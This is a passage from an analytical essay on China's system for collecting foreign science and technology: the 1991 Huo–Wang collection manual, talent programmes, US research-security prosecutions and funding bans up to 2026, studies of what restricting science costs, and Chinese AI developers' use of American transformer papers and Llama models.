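By 1966 the Chinese system held 11,000 foreign periodicals, more than five million patents and several hundred thousand product samples, and it exchanged documents with more than 50 countries. Hannas and colleagues write that the system was already giving critical support to work on nuclear weapons, satellites and military computers. By contrast, Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, argues that most Chinese industry under Mao copied foreign products, but the strategic weapons programmes did mainly original work because they could not get foreign technology or know-how. The two accounts are compatible if weapon designers could read the physics in journals but had to work out the engineering themselves. Historians would need cases as well documented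 as the Soviet use of Peierls's paper on critical mass to settle how much this reading contributed.

The Cultural Revolution disrupted the system for about a decade. The national meetings resumed in 1975, and in 1978 ISTIC admitted its first graduate students in the subject.

### The 1991 manual

*Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991) is a 361-page book based on a course for graduate students at the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center. A Beijing publisher sold it openly, but Western analysts paid little attention to it for about ten years. One reviewer then called it "China's Spy Guide". Hannas and colleagues consider the nickname exaggerated because the book deals with open sources.

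Huo and Wang wanted collectors to start with what users needed. In their opening chapter, *A Summary of Collection Work*, they compare the old kind of collector to a man who waits by a tree trunk for a rabbit to run into it. Such collectors built up a library, judged it by its size and waited for readers. Huo and Wang drew instead on Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who returned from the United States in 1955 and led China's missile programme. In 1983 Qian proposed treating collection as a science. He defined intelligence as the knowledge required to understand a particular problem, so a journal on a shelf is only information, and it yields intelligence when somebody uses it to solve a problem.

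Huo and Wang admitted that this was hard to put into practice. Few users could say accurately what they needed, and military users were sometimes unwilling to. The VPK had dealt with this by making Soviet designers compare their projects with Western equivalents, but Huo and Wang still relied mostly on surveys. They also wanted a better measure of success than the number of items collected. They borrowed from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a target with limited resources, and suggested estimating the probability that a collector would find the needed item before the user's deadline, but they had no working method for calculating it.

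Their chapter *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed* compares conversations, physical objects, documents and databases. Scientists may talk about a result two or three years before it appears in print, and a listener can ask about details that papers leave out. But few collectors get the chance, and what they hear is forgotten or distorted. Engineers can measure and test an object if they can afford it and have the skill to understand it, but visitors to an exhibition cannot take the exhibits apart. Documents are cheap, plentiful and searchable, but they arrive late and are harder to apply. Huo and Wang still considered documents the most basic source, though they complained that Chinese scientists relied on them too heavily. The Corson panel had made much the same distinction between papers and know-how nine years earlier.

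Much of the chapter is practical advice on buying American publications. The Pentagon gives its technical reports AD numbers, and Huo and Wang explain which number series were confidential, which had limited distribution and which anyone could buy from NTIS. They advise collectors to keep checking the restricted ones. By their count, American officials had lifted the restrictions on 36,000 reports by 1977 and on more than 20,000 since. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics sold its conference papers directly, and collectors could also buy them from the British publisher Jane's or through a member who got a discount. A publication of the US Congress took about a year to arrive through China's state import company, two to three months through an office abroad, and two to three weeks through a commercial document supplier.

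The manual's reference list for Chinese collectors includes report AD-A160564, a white paper the Pentagon had issued six years earlier, in 1985, to warn about Soviet collection. The list does not show what the collectors learned from it.

### Eighty per cent from public material

The best-known claim in the manual is that 80 per cent or more of intelligence can come from public material. Huo and Wang attribute this figure to foreign experts who used "probability analysis". They did not measure it themselves, and they do not explain how to count a unit of intelligence. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how valuable public material is, since most of the VPK's important acquisitions were not open, even though most of the documents its collectors acquired were.

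Huo and Wang add that the remaining 20 per cent or less has to come from reconnaissance satellites, electronic eavesdropping and agents who buy or steal. They also advise anyone seeking an organisation's internal material to study the positions, attitudes and psychology of its staff. This advice is close to instruction in recruiting sources, and it appears in the same chapter as the tips on ordering conference papers. Open and covert collection would also have helped each other, because someone who has read a laboratory's reports knows what is missing from them and who is likely to have it.

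The chapter's longest example is about collecting secrets released by mistake. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and then gave up. Investigators found that reviewers at the Los Alamos laboratory had gone through 388,000 classified documents in 33 days, or about 1,000 per reviewer per day. The reviewers had wrongly released about 5 per cent of them, including at least eight highly secret items on thermonuclear weapons. Huo and Wang contradict themselves about Morland, writing first that he copied one of these reports in the library and later that he had seen nothing classified. They concluded that nobody could predict such errors, so collectors had to check likely places regularly and not expect quick results.

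### Duplicate libraries

By 1991 China had about 4,000 organisations collecting foreign science and technology, and Huo and Wang thought much of the work was done badly. In *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, they describe institutes that each tried to build a complete library. Some regions had duplicate copies that hardly anyone read, while others could not get what they needed. The Soviet Union, by contrast, usually bought only three to five subscriptions to any foreign periodical. Foreign publications were also becoming more expensive as China's currency fell, and many institutes were buying less each year.

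Huo and Wang had reason to make the situation sound bad, because they were arguing for reform and more respect for collectors, whom others saw as clerks. But the State Science and Technology Commission complained of much the same faults in January 1989 and added that staff still did most of the storage and handling by hand. Defence officials had begun dividing subscriptions among their institutes in 1986, starting with the most expensive journals.

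### Who does the work, and how many people

In 1989 the Commission named five national centres. ISTIC covered engineering, the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences covered the natural sciences, and the others handled military technology, patents and standards. Below them came the information institutes of the ministries, then those of the provinces and cities. In 2000 the State Council linked ISTIC, the Academy's library and three other technical libraries in an online National Science and Technology Library. Staff at these institutions buy and index foreign material, translate some of it, look up answers to laboratories' questions and write reports for officials. By 2005 researchers were looking up much of the material themselves. According to Hannas and colleagues, the networks had 27 million users that year, and slightly more than a million people used them to reach foreign sources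 directly.

CSET put the workforce at about 100,000 in 2021, counting collectors, analysts and "field operatives". Its summary does not explain how it calculated that number, which is much higher than earlier counts. Chinese sources reported more than 25,000 people in 412 institutes in 1985. Miao also included some 3,000 small units in companies and laboratories, for a total of 60,000 people. By 2005 the official institutes had shrunk to 15,782 people, partly because of automation. CSET's estimate is more than six times that, so either most of the people it counted work outside those institutes or the system grew very fast after 2005. The estimate is best treated as a rough one based on a broad definition, much like the Corson panel members' unexplained "perhaps 100,000" for the Soviet Union.

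Hannas and colleagues argue that the decline to 15,782 information workers is misleading, because the number per 100 research staff rose from about three in 1997 to nearly six in 2005. But the 2005 ratio implies that China had only some 280,000 research staff, far fewer than it actually had, so the calculation presumably leaves out companies and most universities.

A headcount doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories gained. If Huo and Wang were right about the duplicate libraries, many of the 60,000 people Miao counted were repeating other people's work.

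### Science diplomats and their wish lists

China's Ministry of Science and Technology also looks for foreign companies that Chinese firms could do business with. Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) report in *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* that the ministry has more than 140 science diplomats in 52 countries. The ministry asks Chinese companies and institutes to list the technology they want on forms. The diplomats then look for it with help from overseas Chinese professional associations and from the United Front, a network through which the Communist Party cultivates people outside it. The diplomats also arrange events where Chinese investors negotiate with foreign businesses. China's Houston consulate co-sponsored a series of these events that drew about 300 American businesses a year from 2017 to 2019.

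The forms resemble the VPK's requirements, but the ministry publishes its diplomats' findings in a monthly bulletin, and the usual way to acquire the technology is through an investment, a licence or a joint venture, which are generally legal. The United Front is less open, since it sometimes passes money for foreign researchers through Chinese universities, which hides its source.

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 642 entries from the bulletins of 2015 to 2020. Russia had the most, with 112, followed by the United States with 77. About a quarter of all entries mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning. Some described technology with military uses, such as an Israeli drone and a Russian video system for watching coastal waters, but the diplomats also recommended a biodegradable coffee cup and an automatic floor cleaner.

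Fedasiuk and colleagues chose 30 of the companies at random to find out whether China had got what it wanted. They concluded that Chinese firms had acquired technology from 14 of them and had made no such deal with eight. There was too little information to judge the other eight.

The count of 14 companies is generous, because only seven had sold a business, licensed a product, taken Chinese investment or signed a partnership. One of those seven deals came five days before the diplomats' report. The evidence for the other seven companies is weaker. One attended a conference in Chengdu, another showed an aircraft concept in Shanghai more than three years before the diplomats wrote about it, and a third had lost a software developer to an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. Fedasiuk and colleagues also had no comparison group, and companies looking for Chinese partners might have found them without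 a diplomat's help. They caution that the list indicates China's intentions, not its capabilities.

### Returnees, talent programmes and joint papers

Scientists who had trained abroad were collecting foreign science and technology for China before ISTIC existed. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) describes a 1949 trip to France by the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Qian gave Communist Party money to his former professor Frédéric Joliot, who had refused Szilard's pact ten years earlier, to buy test equipment and books on atomic energy. Joliot's wife gave another former student radioactive samples to take home. Chinese accounts call the materials "contraband". The same few people arranged both the book purchases, which were presumably legal, and the removal of the samples, which probably was not.

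The Chinese government later recruited on a much larger scale. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the American technology policy institute ITIF, describes Project 111, a 2006 programme that aimed to bring in 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes. The better-known Thousand Talents Plan followed in 2008. Its contract with Charles Lieber, a nanoscientist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, offered up to $50,000 a month and about $1.5 million for joint research in Wuhan.

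The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center acknowledges in *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) that joining such a programme is not illegal in itself. It may become illegal if the recruit hides it from an American funding agency. Brazil writes that some recruits kept their jobs abroad on condition that they did not tell their employers what they were doing in China. Such a condition can make an otherwise ordinary consulting job fraudulent.

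Companies recruit in similar ways. The Chinese chip maker SMIC had hired about 100 employees away from its Taiwanese rival TSMC by 2003. TSMC sued twice for theft of trade secrets, and SMIC paid millions to settle. Engineers who change jobs sometimes take documents with them, but they also take a lot of know-how that courts would not consider a trade secret.

Far more people learned American methods by studying in the United States. USCC (2020), a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that the number of Chinese students and researchers there rose from about 68,000 in 2006–07 to 370,000 in January 2020. About 130,000 were pursuing graduate degrees in science, engineering or mathematics. A doctorate involves years of supervised laboratory work, so these students acquired know-how as well as theory. But many graduates stayed, so American laboratories got much of the benefit.

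Researchers who work together publish papers, but they also talk to each other less publicly. Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) counts more than 100,000 collaborations since 2017 between researchers at American organisations and researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, with a modest decline since 2019. Some were on hypersonic vehicles and anti-jamming communications. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the CCP objects that American taxpayers paid for research with institutions tied to China's defence industry. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) is a case study of federally funded work with Chinese defence laboratories, written for a non-profit that advises universities on such risks.

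These investigations show that contact is common, including in fields where a university should ask questions. They provide weaker evidence of what the Chinese military gained. Strider sells security information to companies and governments, so it has a commercial reason to present the numbers as alarming. A count of collaborations also measures only the first of the Corson panel's four steps and leaves out what the American partners learned.

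### The cases in "Safeguarding Academia"

NCSC's August 2025 bulletin for universities includes some clearly covert approaches. A South Korean consulting firm offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour, and investigators later identified the firm as a front for the Chinese military. An American aerospace professor accepted a student who claimed to come from a civilian institution but was affiliated with a college for military officers. The professor said the student pressed for sensitive information.

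The talent-programme cases are mostly about money and disclosure. A jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese affiliations and failing to report income. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, took paid leave to care for a newborn, spent nearly all of it working in China, and pleaded guilty to a fraud worth $20,189. By NCSC's account, neither man was convicted of passing on secret research. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, Lieber took his expertise to a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen.

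NCSC also treats reading published work as a harm in the bulletin. It writes that China may take the lead in clean energy after refuelling an experimental nuclear reactor without shutting it down, and that China succeeded largely because it could exploit publicly available American research. NCSC cites a MailOnline news story as its source. Chinese engineers were entitled to read that research, and if the example shows a failure, it is that Americans did not build on their own results when they had the same opportunity.

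NCSC lists unsolicited requests for research papers, peer reviews and conference talks as possible signs of espionage. Academics get such requests all the time, so treating them as warning signs will implicate many innocent people. Suppose one in a thousand of the 130,000 Chinese graduate students was collecting for the state, and a screening test flagged all of them and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 130 collectors and about 1,300 others. Both rates are invented, but when collectors are this rare, even a good test would flag mostly innocent people.

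Under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018, prosecutors charged several scientists of Chinese origin and then dropped the cases or lost them. According to CSET, Weinstein, one of the researchers who studied the wish lists, and Ainikki Riikonen argued in a 2021 article that the initiative was counterproductive for American innovation. NCSC says it is concerned about China's government and intelligence services, and that Chinese Americans are often their victims.

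### How much China still depends on foreign work

Chinese officials have doubted whether acquiring foreign technology was working. Long Guoqiang, of a research centre under the State Council, complained that China imported technology without paying attention to absorbing it. Brazil writes that a popular saying described the cycle as importing, falling behind, importing again and falling behind again. The five-year plans that began in 2011 and 2016 emphasised "re-innovation", meaning that Chinese firms should improve on the foreign technology they imported.

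China has since become a leading producer of science. USCC's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) describes a military that succeeded as a "fast follower" and now leads in several technologies. CSET's *Fueling China's Innovation* ranks the Chinese Academy of Sciences first in the world for both papers and highly cited papers in science and engineering. Collecting foreign publications cannot provide results that nobody else has published. Cheung writes that China now does original research alongside its older practice of absorbing foreign technology, and that its planners expect to lose access to Western science permanently. In 2018 a Chinese official newspaper listed 35 technologies for which China depended on other countries, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14. Chinese media had reason to report progress, but the decline is plausible.

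Reading and imported know-how may still have helped China catch up, as stolen information helped keep East German industry from falling further behind, but no comparable study separates their effect from that of China's own spending and education. Foreign papers also remain useful even to a leading scientific country, since Chinese researchers still need to know what others have tried. But it has become less plausible that the United States could hold China back much by publishing less.

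### The proposal for an American counterpart

Every country with a research base monitors foreign science to some extent. The US Air Force, for example, translated Ufimtsev's book. William Hannas, who has spent years documenting China's system, and his colleagues accept that China is hardly alone in adopting other countries' ideas early. They think its system differs in its scale and in how much Chinese research relies on it. Hannas has called the gathering of open sources "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort, in an interview quoted in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something from China's Spy Tactics*.

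Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang want the United States to do the same. CSET argued in 2021 that the United States no longer dominates world research and so may miss an important advance abroad. American intelligence agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, while Chinese analysts turn to them first. CSET proposed a National S&T Analysis Center inside the US government to track foreign research and what China acquires from other countries, because analysts cannot judge China's position without knowing both.

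American researchers had meanwhile lost access to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which had translated foreign publications and broadcasts for decades. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, says that by 2020 its successor's material was available only on government-approved computers. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, has called for restoring public access. Kakutani (2025), in *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"*, proposes that the US government publish a survey of Chinese technology based on open sources and declassified intelligence.

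The case for such a centre does not depend on whether China really employs 100,000 people. A good monitoring service might have found Ufimtsev's book sooner than the Air Force did, but it would still have had to get the book to an engineer like Overholser. Without regular contact with such engineers, an American centre could end up with unread collections like those Huo and Wang complained about in 1991.

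## Research security since 2018 and the measured costs of closing science

While Hannas and Chang wanted Americans to read more Chinese research, the US government was mostly trying to reduce what Chinese institutions could get from American universities. It began with prosecutions in 2018, then added disclosure rules, and by 2026 was cutting off federal money for many joint projects. These measures mainly limited whom American scientists could work with, hire or take money from, and few of them stopped anyone from publishing.

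### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors soon also charged academics who had not told universities or funding agencies about their Chinese posts and grants. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against about 150 people, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but many of the others were abroad and unlikely to face trial, so the conviction rate makes the cases look weaker than they were.

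The academic cases went badly for the government. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but a judge threw out three of them and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The main exception was the conviction of Lieber, the Harvard professor. None of the four was charged with stealing secrets.

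In February 2022 the Justice Department dropped the programme's name. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias, though he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a separate campaign that affected more academics. From 2018 it wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign support. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists involved had lost their jobs. Most of these cases never reached a court, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious the breaches were.

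### Disclosure and visas

In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed funding agencies to require researchers to disclose their foreign appointments and support, and to require the largest recipients of federal research money to set up research security programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. Such programmes include those that require a recruit to hide the arrangement or to hand over intellectual property without permission. The National Science Foundation (NSF) now requires lead researchers to certify every year that they do not belong to one, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*.

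The problem in cases like Lieber's was concealment. Disclosure addresses that problem and leaves researchers free to publish, so it is consistent with NSDD-189.

Visa limits keep people out altogether. A May 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers tied to institutions that supported "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

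### The funding bans of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access databases, many of which hold genetic and health records. Researchers need permission to use these databases, so they are not open sources. In May NIH stopped making new awards that passed money to foreign partners until it had a better way of tracking the funds.

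NSF went further on 8 July 2026, announcing that its money could no longer support work with organisations on any of 12 government lists. Senior researchers on a grant would also have to give up any post at a listed organisation, and any research support from one, while the grant lasted, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF had previously approved such collaborations case by case. The lists name hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories. *Science*, quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described the policy as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions.

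NSF planned to begin applying the policy on 1 October 2026. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* warns staff that the policy also covers an American university's former students and postdoctoral researchers if they take jobs at a listed institution. A professor could therefore have to stop working with a former student halfway through a joint project.

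The Pentagon had already taken a similar approach, ordering 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, as Peck reported in October in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The audits ended more than 80 collaborations, according to a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The Pentagon had also added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist, which the Chinese state newspaper China Daily criticised in *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026).

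The broadest proposal came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which published its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) on 29 May. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the rule would stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaboration with foreign adversaries or with any country under certain sanctions or security restrictions, though a political appointee could make exceptions. OMB cited the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's dealings with China, but that law covers only projects between the two countries, while the OMB rule would also cover multinational ones. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argued that a single Chinese member could force Americans out of a consortium of a thousand physicists, and that the other members would be unlikely to all leave with them.

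Stand Up for Science also warned that the rule could indirectly restrict publication. American export rules exempt fundamental research, but not if the researchers have accepted restrictions on it for national security reasons. The group argued that a ban on certain collaborators would count as such a restriction, so much ordinary university science would lose the exemption and might need export licences. Nobody has tested this reading. The government could avoid the problem by stating in the rule that the exemption still applies.

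Congress passed a stopgap funding law that bars OMB from completing the rule before 11 December 2026. The vote was 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). These votes are weak evidence of Congress's views on working with China, because the law also kept the government open and the OMB rule would have changed much else, including who approves grants. In November NSF dropped its plan to follow OMB's proposal, van Deelen reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). NSF removed only the provisions that rested solely on that proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule. The July ban on listed institutions has a separate basis, so it presumably survives.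 A bill in Congress, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would apply a similar ban to all federally funded research awards.

The bans mainly restrict the spread of know-how, since Chinese scientists can still read any paper that an NSF grant pays for. If the aim is to keep know-how from the Chinese military, the bans are better targeted than limits on publishing would be. But Americans also lose access to what their Chinese partners know. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, said in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) that in much of the work on making and measuring quantum materials, "researchers in China are the world leaders". The newspaper had an interest in quoting someone who would say this, but Kivelson was describing his own field, and he said his research depends on knowing the details of experiments at several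 Chinese universities.

### Allied rules

Canada announced a ban in January 2024 that is narrower than NSF's, which applies to every subject. Canada refuses federal grants only for work on listed sensitive technologies, and only if a researcher on the project has ties to one of about 100 named institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive fields to get security clearance before they arrive, and extended the requirement to researchers in 2021. The Council of the European Union recommended in May 2024 that universities assess the risks of each project without singling out particular countries. These differences weaken any American restriction, because a Chinese laboratory that loses an American partner may find a European one.

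### The boycott of German science after 1914

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) is the most detailed study of what scientists lose when international ties break. The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists barred Germans and Austrians from most international meetings, and the boycott did not formally end until 1926.

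Iaria and colleagues checked the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library and found that a leading German chemistry journal, which had taken 26 days to arrive before the war, took about 500 days in 1917 and still took 100 in the early 1920s. They also found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp, relative to work from home, fell by about 85 per cent. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so they probably cited fewer new ones because they had not seen them, rather than out of hostility.

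To estimate the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They grouped the scientists by field and country, and measured how much each group had relied before the war on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers from the other camp. American biochemists had relied on such papers heavily, while American biologists had mostly used American research. If losing foreign research did harm, the biochemists' output should have fallen relative to the biologists'.

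The estimates imply that output fell by about 33 per cent among scientists who had lost access to foreign research. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, the implied fall was 55 per cent compared with a group that used only frontier work from home. Scientists who had lost access also introduced fewer new technical terms that later appeared in American patents, and they wrote fewer of the papers that led to Nobel nominations, though this last result is based on only 234 people because nominations are rare. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost far more output than the rest.

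War disrupts research in many other ways, but the results held up when Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same camp and year, controlled for war deaths, and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. They also found a fall when they looked only at American scientists, who worked far from the fighting. But scientists who had relied on research from foreign allies seemed to lose about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research, and in the main test a difference of that size could arise by chance about one time in seven. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the general disruption of travel and post.

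The gap in output also had not closed by 1930, which is odd because the journals had been arriving almost normally for several years. Perhaps the scientists had fallen too far behind to catch up, or had lost contacts that journals could not replace. If so, the study measures the loss of conferences and colleagues as well as papers, and a government that only delayed publication would have a smaller effect.

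Someone who wants to restrict publication could reasonably cite this study, since it shows that scientists do worse without a rival's best work. But cutting off that work took a war and a boycott by a dozen countries, and American scientists, whose country took part in the boycott, were among those who did worse.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross studied a policy much closer to restricting publication. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Gross compared technologies that had received many secrecy orders with those that had received few.

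He found that companies shifted their inventive work away from the affected technologies, and that other inventors built less on the inventions the government had kept secret. Secrecy also held back commercial use. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

Gross's study is the most relevant of these to withholding results, because the inventors kept their laboratories and colleagues and lost only the right to disclose. It supports the Corson panel's warning that secrecy meant for foreigners also slows Americans down. It does not establish what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions, so it cannot show whether the orders did more good than harm. Patents also differ from papers. Inventors under secrecy orders lost the prospect of an exclusive right to sell their inventions, which may explain much of the move to other fields. A university scientist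 kept from publishing loses credit rather than an exclusive right.

### The NIH investigations

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, a 2024 study by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang, used the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others. The difference was clearer when the study took citations into account, and larger in fields with more NIH funding and more Chinese collaboration.

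Most of these people were never under investigation. In interviews, scientists said they had given up projects and contacts because they feared getting into trouble. The pandemic may explain part of the decline, since it covered the last two years of the data and China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, but the decline also fits what the scientists said.

These scientists could still publish their work and read Chinese papers, so the study estimates the harm from losing collaborators and working under suspicion. That makes it relevant to the NSF and Pentagon bans. It provides little evidence about a rule under which a laboratory keeps its staff and partners but withholds certain results.

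### Whether China lost more

A country may accept some damage to its own research if its rival suffers more. None of the studies above shows whether the rival does, because Iaria and colleagues pooled the two camps in their main estimates, Gross looked at American inventors, and Jia and her co-authors looked mainly at American scientists.

*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon, Raviv Murciano-Goroff and Jiusi Xiao, examines the effects of rising tensions between the United States and China on science in both countries. As tensions rose, scientists in China cited American research much less, while American scientists cited Chinese research as much as before. This did not noticeably reduce the average productivity of researchers in China. In the United States, ethnically Chinese scientists became 2 to 6 per cent less productive. Between 2016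 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and more of them went to other English-speaking countries.

On these figures the United States did worse, but the figures cover different kinds of groups. The American loss was measured in the group under most pressure, while the Chinese result is an average over a much larger population, most of whom may never have depended on American colleagues. Chinese authors can also read American papers and choose not to cite them. Flynn and his co-authors concluded that there was no clear winner.

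In their 2023 paper, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors found that Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, the group most likely to suffer, published lower-quality work after the China Initiative began. The decline was greatest among the most productive researchers and in fields where the United States was dominant. American pressure therefore hurt some of China's best scientists by making collaboration harder, not by keeping papers from them.

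China also gained some scientists. *Caught in the Crossfire*, by Yu Xie and colleagues, tracked scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. The share moving to China rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021. Much of that rise predates the China Initiative, and better jobs in China probably explain part of it. But 72 per cent of the Chinese-American researchers who answered the paper's survey said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists who move take years of know-how with them, including unpublished knowledge that the restrictions were supposed to protect.

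The results from both periods suggest that when scientific ties break, the side that relied more on the other's best work loses more. In 1982 that side was plainly the Soviet Union. Between the United States and China, the answer now depends on the field, and in a field like Kivelson's the side that loses more may be the United States.

### Losses that never happened

Defenders of research security reply that these studies measure only the harm that restrictions do. If a rule stops a Chinese weapons laboratory from learning how to make a better alloy, no paper or patent records it. The objection is fair, because Gross could observe which inventions American companies did not build on, but had no way to observe any weapons that Germany was kept from building.

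Prevented losses do sometimes leave evidence. Fermi's withheld figure for carbon is probably one example, and Vetrov's documents listed what Line X had failed to get. American agencies could also publish more about their decisions. The Pentagon's audits ended more than 80 collaborations, but that figure alone does not show whether any of them would have helped develop a weapon.

The best-documented recent case of a prevented loss is that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted GE Aviation's methods for making jet-engine fan blades from composite materials. In 2017 his associates invited a GE engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI and the company found out and used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

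This case supports the defenders on one point, because the approach began with an academic invitation, and a rule requiring researchers to report trips made on such invitations might catch similar cases. But the FBI stopped Xu through ordinary counter-intelligence work, seven months before the China Initiative began. He was after manufacturing secrets that GE had never published, so limits on scientific papers would not have protected them.

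## What Chinese AI developers have taken from American work, 2017–2026

GE had kept its fan-blade methods secret, but Google published the design that nearly all large language models use, including those built in China. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, a neural network that lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can work on all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The paper gave the equations and settings, and Google put working code online.

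Two later papers helped developers decide how to use their computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in computing power. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, corrected the advice on dividing that power between a bigger model and more training text, finding that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, beat one four times as large that was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

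DeepMind's ratio was as easy to learn from a paper as Fermi's figure for carbon would have been. But to use it, a reader still needed thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and engineers who could keep a training run going for weeks.

Chinese developers cite these papers, so their use is well documented. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published a paper on its first large models in January 2024. Its engineers wrote that their design largely followed Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. They also repeated the scaling experiments and found that the best balance between model size and the amount of training text depended on the text's quality. So they had understood the American results well enough to add to them. The citations don't show how long DeepSeek would have needed to find the same things alone.

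### Llama and ChatBIT

A company gives away more by releasing a model's weights (its parameters) than by publishing a paper. The recipient gets a working model without paying to train it, and can adapt it with a modest number of chips and some specialised text. It does not get the training data or learn everything the developer did.

Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies leaked within about a week. Meta released the next version publicly that July. In November 2023, outside programmers noticed that a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI had Llama's architecture with some parts renamed. The company said it had trained the weights from scratch. If so, it had borrowed a design that Meta had already published, but had paid for the training, which is the expensive part.

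The best-known military case is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported in November 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for the field. They claimed good results but did not say how they had measured them or whether the armed forces used the system. Meta replied that the model was outdated and that its licence prohibited military use, though a licence is hard to enforce against a foreign army that already has the model.

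In the Corson panel's terms, ChatBIT is a case of acquisition and some absorption, but there is no evidence of military effect. The Chinese military also needs Llama less than it did. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

### How distillation works

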